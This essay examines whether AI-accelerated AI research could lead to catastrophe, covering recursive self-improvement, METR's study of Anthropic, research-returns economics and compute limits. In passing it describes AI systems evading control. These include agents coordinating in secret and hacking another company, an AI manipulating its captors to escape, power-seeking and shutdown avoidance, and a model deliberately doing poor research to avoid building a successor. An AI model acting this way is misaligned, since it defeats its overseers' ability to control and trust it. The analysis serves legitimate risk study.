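# Whether faster AI progress leads to catastrophe: technical barriers, physical limits and human intervention

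## The argument from faster AI to catastrophe, and where it can fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer models that companies train on vast amounts of text, code and other data, using specialised chips. These companies now also use the systems to help build new ones. Some researchers expect this feedback to keep accelerating AI progress until people can no longer control AI systems, or until whoever controls them gains enormous destructive power. Others expect the acceleration to fade, or think that change outside the laboratory will be slow enough for people to adapt.

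Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three worse outcomes that count as existential: the death of every living human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive (perhaps comfortably) but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's future. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity and left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Evidence that AI could cause such a disaster is therefore not enough to show that it could end humanity. An argument for extinction also has to explain why humanity's geographic spread and ability to adapt would not prevent it.

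### Three things people call acceleration

AI progress can be fast without accelerating in the strict sense, if systems improve by the same amount every year. Whether progress counts as accelerating depends somewhat on how it is measured. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes capability as A and its rate of change as dA/dt. When dA/dt = kA, with k constant, A grows exponentially, so each year adds more than the year before while the growth rate k stays the same. Most people in the field would call that steady progress. By this measure, AI acceleration means that k increases.

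AI can increase k by helping with AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the change to AI. Human researchers were still running the process. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If it is right, progress has sped up, but by a limited amount. At a constant 1.9 times the old rate, ten years of advances would take a little over five.

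Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This requires each speed-up to help produce the next, so one doubling of the pace is not enough. They acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly where an explosion would begin, which makes it difficult to sound an alarm at the start of one.

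This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, but the term has two meanings, and a headline may mean either. The Indian Express uses it only for an AI system that designs its successor with no human involved. Ord also includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. The loop is already running at Anthropic by Ord's definition, but not by the newspaper's.

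### The five links

Spelled out, the argument from speed to disaster goes like this:

1. AI research speeds itself up. AI systems take over more of the work of building better AI systems, and their help more than makes up for the fact that new ideas get harder to find.
2. Hardware, energy and data suffice. The chips, electricity and training material exist, or arrive soon enough, to carry the process to dangerous levels.
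3. Capability turns into power to act in the world. Systems that perform well on a screen gain access to money, machines, networks and laboratories, or to people who do what they recommend.
4. That power causes mass harm, through deliberate misuse, through accident, or because the systems pursue aims of their own.
5. People fail to notice, or they notice and fail to stop it.

Each link needs its own evidence. An AI system proving a hard theorem is weak evidence for link 1 and hardly any evidence for link 4. Sienicki and Sienicki's main methodological demand is that support for one step not be treated as support for the whole pathway.

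Link 4 does not require machines to hate us, although it can sound that way, and outsiders misread it more often than any other link. A system with a badly specified goal could seek resources and try to avoid being switched off because both may help it achieve that goal. Whether a given system would do so depends on how its developers built it and what constraints it works under, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that not every capable AI must seek power.

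Speed enters the argument at link 1 but adds most to the risk at link 5. Ord gives four reasons to think so. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding. It could let a single system with bad aims corrupt every system after it. Bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable systems. A rival a few months behind would also be much further behind in capability, which makes it more likely that one winner takes everything. These are reasons why speed could leave people unready for a danger they might otherwise have handled, but they don't show that a fast-improving AI would be dangerous in itself.

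Some routes to catastrophe don't need all five links, so refuting one link doesn't rule out catastrophe. If link 1 fails and AI keeps improving at a steady pace, the same capabilities may still arrive later, with links 2 to 5 intact. Someone who misuses an existing AI system needs neither link 1 nor most of link 2, because the system and its chips are already there. Gradual disempowerment skips more links, because it needs neither an intelligence explosion nor a day of mass death. In the version that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, institutions hand consequential decisions to AI systems, people's real say shrinks, and eventually people lose the means of taking those decisions back.

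Delegation alone isn't enough to cause catastrophe. People can reverse it as long as they keep effective decision rights and have something to replace the systems with. Every route therefore still depends on link 5, people failing to notice or failing to act. The analysis is conceptual, includes no estimate of how likely any route is, and presents the slow routes as open possibilities rather than forecasts.

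### From Good to Vinge

The worry predates most of the technology. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the passage in a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), writing that a good enough machine can design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then occur. He thought it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and concluded that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come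 into conflict.

The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Although it is the founding text of this argument, the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

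Good's reasoning covers little beyond link 1, and even there it doesn't establish how much better each machine's successor would be. If every generation improved on the last by half as much as the one before (a gain of 1, then 1/2, then 1/4), the gains would continue forever but never total more than 2. An explosion requires gains to stay large as the easy ideas run out and new generations to keep arriving quickly.

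In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) put a date on the idea: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 date has not yet passed. Good had earlier thought that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which proved wrong.

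Vinge contributed more to link 5 of the argument. Good had called the machine humanity's last necessary invention, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He thought laws against superhuman AI would fail because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought confining the machine would fail too, because a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly would, over years of the prisoner's own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape. He considered human extinction a possible result, and not necessarily the most frightening one.

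He also said he might be wrong if single neurons computed far more than most people supposed, which could leave the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because the design work would be too complex to automate. The result would look like both a golden age and an end of progress.

Both men argued from definitions, trends in hardware and analogies. Neither had any data on machines doing research.

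### What Chan and colleagues add

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Unlike Good and Vinge, Chan and colleagues wrote when there was something to measure. Anthropic reports, for instance, that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and code is only part of research. The paper concentrates on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

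They then describe three ways in which an explosion could do harm. Capabilities could outrun society's ability to steer and adapt. Defences might speed up as well, and in computer security they could keep pace, but in biology they probably could not. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject each recipient. The order of events also matters, because AI systems able to help with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

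People could also lose control of the systems. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot what has gone wrong, and later they lose the expertise to do so. Nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems. A system with aims its makers did not intend could "poison" its successors or break out of its test environment. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), meant to work separately, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They raise lasting escape only as something that more capable systems might manage. At the extreme, they think, this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

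The last route to catastrophe is people using AI to gain or keep power, which could happen even if the AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. Checks on power between states, companies or branches of government work only while no single actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state that turned a modest lead in AI into a decisive military one would break that condition, and rivals that saw this coming might strike first. A government that automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

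The paper is frank about its own weak points. On the explosion itself it names four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limited compute (the computing hardware and the operations it performs) and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as training runs that take months however clever the researcher. Its authors think that AI could overcome these, while calling the evidence mixed and in places indirect; much turns on estimates of r, a number for the returns to research effort. On the harm that might follow, they give these reasons for doubt:

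- AI systems may become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or computer security, long before they do so in general, which would give society more time.
- Even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.
- AI could speed up safety research, and the ways in which societies steer and adapt.
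- If capabilities spread quickly to many actors they could help to preserve checks on power, and gains in fields that favour the defender could make the world more stable.

The first two of these delay dangerous capability, and the others help people use the extra time or keep any one actor from getting too far ahead. None is a reason to think dangerous capability is impossible, so Chan and colleagues can accept all four and still want urgent preparation. Their case for action rests on the possibility of severe outcomes and the high stakes, and it doesn't include a probability of catastrophe.

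### Ceilings, delays and interventions

A brake is anything that caps, delays or interrupts a step between AI progress and catastrophe. There are three kinds, and much confusion in this debate comes from mistaking one for another.

A ceiling is a level that the process cannot pass. Water in an open pan at sea level stops warming at about 100 °C, however high the flame. Ord models growth with a ceiling at K using the equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is far below K, the second term is tiny and the curve looks like an ordinary exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. It is therefore hard to tell from the early part of the curve where the ceiling lies. AI must have ceilings because computation obeys physical limits. Chan and colleagues make the same point and add that nobody knows how much progress is possible before AI reaches them. But a ceiling protects people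 only if it lies below the level at which catastrophe becomes possible, and a ceiling at a million times today's capability would not protect them.

Chip factories take years to build and clinical trials take years to run, so a shortage of either may delay a danger without removing it. A useful metaphor from Sienicki and Sienicki is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. It is only a metaphor because, as they warn, the two have no common unit. A delay slows the growth in what AI systems can do, and the gap narrows if control keeps improving meanwhile. If control doesn't improve, perhaps because the same chip shortage holds up safety experiments or because legislators relax, the gap reaches the same width later and the delay has prevented nothing. For example, if a new capability would make some biological attack possible in two years and adequate defences take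 five years to build, a three-year delay is just enough, provided that somebody starts building now.

This assumption often goes unstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the reassurance that developers will build advanced AI gradually, learning more at each stage and adding guardrails as they go. Gradual development makes it possible for developers to learn and add guardrails, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

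An intervention is a human act that stops or redirects the process. Ord lists several that could apply to recursive self-improvement, including careful monitoring, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and enforced pauses at set levels. Unlike a chip shortage, an intervention can target the dangerous part and leave the rest alone. But it requires people to see the danger, have the authority to act, and keep acting while rivals are tempted to defect. Vinge's case against bans is that interventions of this kind never hold.

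A low enough ceiling would justify concluding that a catastrophe won't happen by that route. A delay justifies concluding only that it won't happen yet, and an intervention only that it won't happen while people keep the intervention up.

### Who expects what

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is among those who expect both an intelligence explosion and a disaster. He sees no clear bottleneck in METR's findings on Anthropic and thinks an explosion this soon would probably kill everyone. He also lists ways this might not happen: governments could stop the laboratories, the laboratories could stop themselves, the estimates could be wrong, or the results could matter less than he expects.

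In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also take very rapid progress seriously. They foresee hard decisions about new weapons, concentrated power and the rights of digital minds, which people could make well or badly, and they reject the view that the outcome depends entirely on whether AI systems have the right aims. They offer the last century as a precedent, because it was chaotic and often tragic, yet the world was richer and freer by the end of it.

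A third group, which includes people who regard AI as a normal technology that spreads at the pace of earlier ones, expects neither, at least not soon. Naam, a critic of the popular forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing far shorter tasks than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. He uses little or no Anthropic data, so he and METR are partly looking at different companies as well as different measures. The philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their strongest arguments concern speed and scale, that none is decisive, and that they do not dispute the direction of change, which makes most of this scepticism an argument that the change will come later.

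## Whether AI research can speed itself up

An AI company improves its models largely by trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, runs an experiment on the company's chips and reads the results. Most changes don't help. The few that help go into the next large training run, which produces a better model. This process becomes a feedback loop when that model helps find the next changes, by writing code, looking for bugs, proposing experiments or (eventually) running the whole process.

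AI companies already use AI to develop better AI, but people disagree about whether this loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up, because researchers find the easy improvements first, leaving harder ones for later.

### Ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much harder it has become to find new ideas in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but by the mid-2010s each one required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

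If ideas in AI research also get harder to find, a company with a fixed research staff will make slower progress over time, however good the staff are. AI researchers can prevent this slowdown only if their number or ability grows faster than the ideas get harder to find.

I don't think the figure of 18 is strong evidence that they can't. Over the same period, chip density doubled roughly twenty times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. If each doubling of density had also doubled the research workforce, chipmakers would have had far more researchers than they needed. So a feedback loop can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, provided that progress adds research capacity faster than it raises the effort needed for further progress.

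### What r measures

Economists write the comparison as an equation:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

S is software quality, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. L is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of improvement. A lower λ means extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

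While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L grows with S, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Replacing L with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises over time only if the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1.

Suppose λ = 1 and r = 1.5. Then β is 2/3, and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so the next doubling takes about 0.79 times as long. With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. The table shows how far these cases diverge if the first doubling takes six months.

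| r (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

Software keeps improving even when r is 0.7, but more and more slowly, so full automation would bring a burst of progress that fades.

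Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Taken at face value, all three estimates imply that fully automated research would accelerate, producing a thousandfold gain in two or three years.

I wouldn't take these estimates of r at face value. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that S will eventually grow r times as fast, so an economist can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to measure, because software quality has no natural unit and counts of researchers or papers are poor measures of useful work. The bigger problem is that researchers' computing power grew over the same years, and the calculation attributes the gains from those extra chips to research effort. If chips account for half the measured progress and their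 supply then stops growing, an r of 1.5 falls to 0.75, which is too low to sustain an explosion. The estimates also cover only three subfields, each of which is only part of the work of building a leading model.

### Before full automation

No company has automated all of its research, so L does not yet grow one-for-one with S. If a 1% improvement in software raises effective research effort by only φ%, and human hiring continues as before, growth settles at 1/(1 − rφ) times the rate that people alone would have sustained. With r = 1.5 and φ = 1/3, growth settles at twice the old pace and stays there until AI takes over more of the work. Once φ passes 2/3 at the same r, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling.

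So a company can double its speed with AI and still be well short of an explosion. It can also be close to an explosion without seeing anything very dramatic beforehand, because the same formula gives a fivefold speed-up when the feedback is at 80% of the critical strength and a tenfold speed-up at 90%.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists examine how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. They break the loop into separate effects and then combine them. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies so much. In a short METR note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill say that the least certain effect is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress, which is central to whether AI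 research can speed itself up.

They also list ways in which an acceleration could start but not last. Data, training, experiments or the computing needed to run the AI researchers could become scarce, or the gains could stay within research and development instead of spreading to other abilities. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. I read this as a statement of ignorance more than a forecast, because they could think such an acceleration unlikely and still be unable to rule it out.

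### The time it takes to go round

Toby Ord (August 2026) objects to a different part of the model. He argues that growth is truly runaway only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, an infinite number of doublings fit into about 29 months. The equation gives this implausible result because it assumes that every improvement is immediately used to speed up further research. In reality, a person or AI system first has to test the idea, train a model with it and put the model to use.

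Suppose these steps always take at least three months, and each trip round the loop brings one doubling. The first few doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. After that the loop can't get any faster, and growth becomes an ordinary exponential.

An ordinary exponential that doubles every three months still grows sixteenfold a year, compared with fourfold at the start. Ord's point rules out the vertical line on the graph, and it shows that anyone predicting an explosion needs to explain how long each step will take. It doesn't show that progress would be slow enough for people to keep up. Companies can also shorten the steps somewhat by improving the tools around a model, or training an existing model further, instead of starting a new one from scratch. A single trip round the loop could also bring more than one doubling.

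### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had only public benchmarks and company statements from which to guess how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is now the best evidence.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces, the data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code. Anthropic declined a few requests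 and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

The growth figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

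The estimated acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic's publicly released Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the company's old trend line, within the margin of error, while Claude Mythos Preview scored almost six points above it. Zvi accepts that a sceptic who had only public models to go on could once have reasonably concluded that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

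The estimate of 1.9 also depends on statistical choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would mean that 1.9 is too high. I think this is the most important weakness in the public evidence, because the size of the measured speed-up depends on the baseline.

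METR gives other reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further very recently, and because the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

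The researchers initially thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence of AI progress on ever more computing. Most of them changed their minds, although they still disagree among themselves. Their change of mind is some evidence for readers, since the public can't see what caused it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People came up with that technique, and a new technique can raise the pace once without making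 the next one easier to find.

METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% is right, AI contributes roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the total speed-up of 1.9 times, so the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7 times.

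Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and does little research on its own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change. In the model, this means φ is still well below 1. A pace 1.7 times the old one fits equally well with a loop that has already settled at about 40% of the critical strength and with one that is getting stronger every month. A single year of data isn't enough to distinguish them.

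METR saw no sign that a lack of new algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop further AI progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the finding that matters most for the next year.

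### What Anthropic kept back

METR wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks",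 including how the company measures up to its safety policy.

There is some reason to seek evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

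The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November study and Anthropic's policy. It seemed to her that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

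### Twelve times, eight times, twice

Several other numbers from Anthropic are much larger than METR's, and people sometimes quote them as though they measured the same thing.

In informal polls on the office messaging system, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

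If research effort really had risen twelvefold while the pace only doubled, λ would have to be about 0.28, ignoring the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Almost all of the extra effort would be going to waste, perhaps in queues for chips. It seems more likely to me that the self-reports are far too high, although both explanations could be partly true.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a similar point about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose AI altogether if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers a gain of that kind very unlikely.

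Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) estimates what the figure implies for research as a whole, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He applies several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output.

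As a rough example, if coding contributes one third of the value of research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If coding contributes half, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. Both numbers are lower if the AI-written code is wordier than what people used to write, or does things nobody would previously have thought worth doing. Kwa works at METR and says that others there disagree with him.

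So the 12, the 8 and the 2 don't conflict. They measure how productive people feel, how much code they produce and how quickly the company's models improve on benchmarks, and only the last directly measures the pace of AI progress. Kwa's estimate and METR's are close, but they are also estimates of different things. Doubling each researcher's output would double the company's pace only if λ were 1 and nothing else slowed the research.

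### The case against a lasting acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful general case against the idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, which he thinks its defenders have not provided. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that any process with many parts is eventually limited by the part that is slowest to improve, and that physical resources run out. He also points out that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear improvements in performance.

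Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, and was especially right when the argument consisted mostly of Good's definition and some trend lines. But r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so his first reason is not a separate objection once r has been estimated. His point about linear improvements is also weaker than it appears. Suppose each doubling of S brings the same gain in performance. If the doublings come at regular intervals, performance rises in a straight line, as he says. If r is above 1, they come faster and faster, and performance accelerates too. The issue doesn't arise for METR's study, because its index measures performance rather than inputs.

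His point about the slowest part is much harder to answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, makes the economic version of it, arguing that growth may be limited by tasks that are essential yet hard to improve, however good we get at everything else. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and the remaining 10% takes people as long as ever, research goes only ten times faster. If AI does 99%, research goes a hundred times faster. Such bottlenecks are probably the best reason to expect an acceleration to level off.

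Tasks that resist automation are a reason to expect the speed-up in AI research to level off, but a weaker reason to expect it to level off at a harmless pace. At ten times the current pace, a decade of progress takes one year. To rule out an explosion in the sense used by Chan and colleagues, these tasks have to make up a fairly large part of the research, and that part has to stay large while AI companies do everything they can to shrink it. Plausible candidates are judging which experiments are worth running and noticing when a promising result is wrong. METR's interviews suggest that these are still mostly human work at Anthropic. How long that will remain so depends on the next few generations of models, and general economic arguments can't settle it.

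The benchmarks may also be misleading, as Naam's records of real work at OpenAI and Google suggest. He and METR can both be right about most of this, because METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks. A company could double its pace on those tasks while hardly speeding up messy, open-ended work. Research contains a lot of messy work, so in that case the feedback loop would be weaker than the index suggests.

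They disagree about the direction of the error. The widening gap that Naam describes would mean benchmark growth overstates progress. METR worries about this too, but also points to evidence that Anthropic's index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. More benchmark scores won't resolve this disagreement. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's evaluations of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. A record of how long real research projects take at several companies, with and without AI, kept over a few years, would help most. Cunningham and Whitfill say that the companies have published a lot of useful data in recent months and could publish much more.

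Extrapolations that predict rapid progress deserve the same suspicion. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's internal figures on how much of its research Claude leads and projects that Claude will lead most of it by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, and the slowest-part argument is strongest against this assumption. But forecasts of little change have a poor record too. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

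I think AI has probably made research at one leading company about 1.5 to 2 times faster on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Whether this continues depends on φ, which is rising, and r, which is very poorly known. A self-sustaining acceleration in the next few years is a realistic possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely. The evidence against it is about as indirect as the evidence for it.

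### Whether AI systems would want better successors

All of this assumes that AI systems capable of improving AI will do so. Peter Salib, a law professor, questions this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry about building systems smarter than themselves because those systems might have different goals and the power to pursue them. Salib argues that an AI system with goals of its own would face the same problem, since a more capable successor might work against those goals or replace the system outright. Unless the system knows how to make a successor share its goals, it has a reason not to build one, and it may be capable enough to recognize this.

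I find Salib's argument convincing as far as it goes. It exposes a tension in some stories of catastrophe, which assume both that a machine will protect its goals from human interference and that it will willingly hand over to a replacement it doesn't understand. But several things would have to be true for this reluctance to slow AI progress much. The system must care about goals that extend beyond its current task. It must regard its successor as something other than a continuation of itself, which is less obvious when the successor is a further-trained copy. It must not have solved the problem of passing on its goals, which may be easier for a machine that can inspect and edit its own copies than it is for us. And it must be able to refuse to help build its successor.

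Companies currently drive the loop METR studied because they want better models. A model can help debug training code without wanting a successor. Salib's argument would start to matter once AI systems were directing the research. Even then, a system that did not want a successor might not say so. It could deliberately do poor work and let its developers believe that the ideas had run out. That would slow the loop down, but it would also mean that the developers had lost control of their research.

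## Compute, data and slow experiments as limits on AI research

The feedback loop in AI research depends on research effort, which AI could make extremely cheap. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. But these AI researchers would still have to share the company's chips, learn from the data it has and wait for its training runs to finish.

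*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides compute into three uses: running the AI researchers, running their experiments, and training the next model. A company that gives more compute to one use has less for the others until it gets more chips, which take years to arrive. The usual test of whether AI software could improve itself explosively therefore assumes a fixed stock of hardware.

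### More researchers, same chips

Economists describe a process that needs several inputs with a production function. Most of this debate uses the constant-elasticity version, which looks like this when compute and labour have equal weight:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (from people or AI systems) and F is the resulting research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Drivers and buses are complements, because a bus company gains little from extra drivers if it has no extra buses.

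When K = L = 1, F = 1. Suppose L then increases 1,000-fold while K stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

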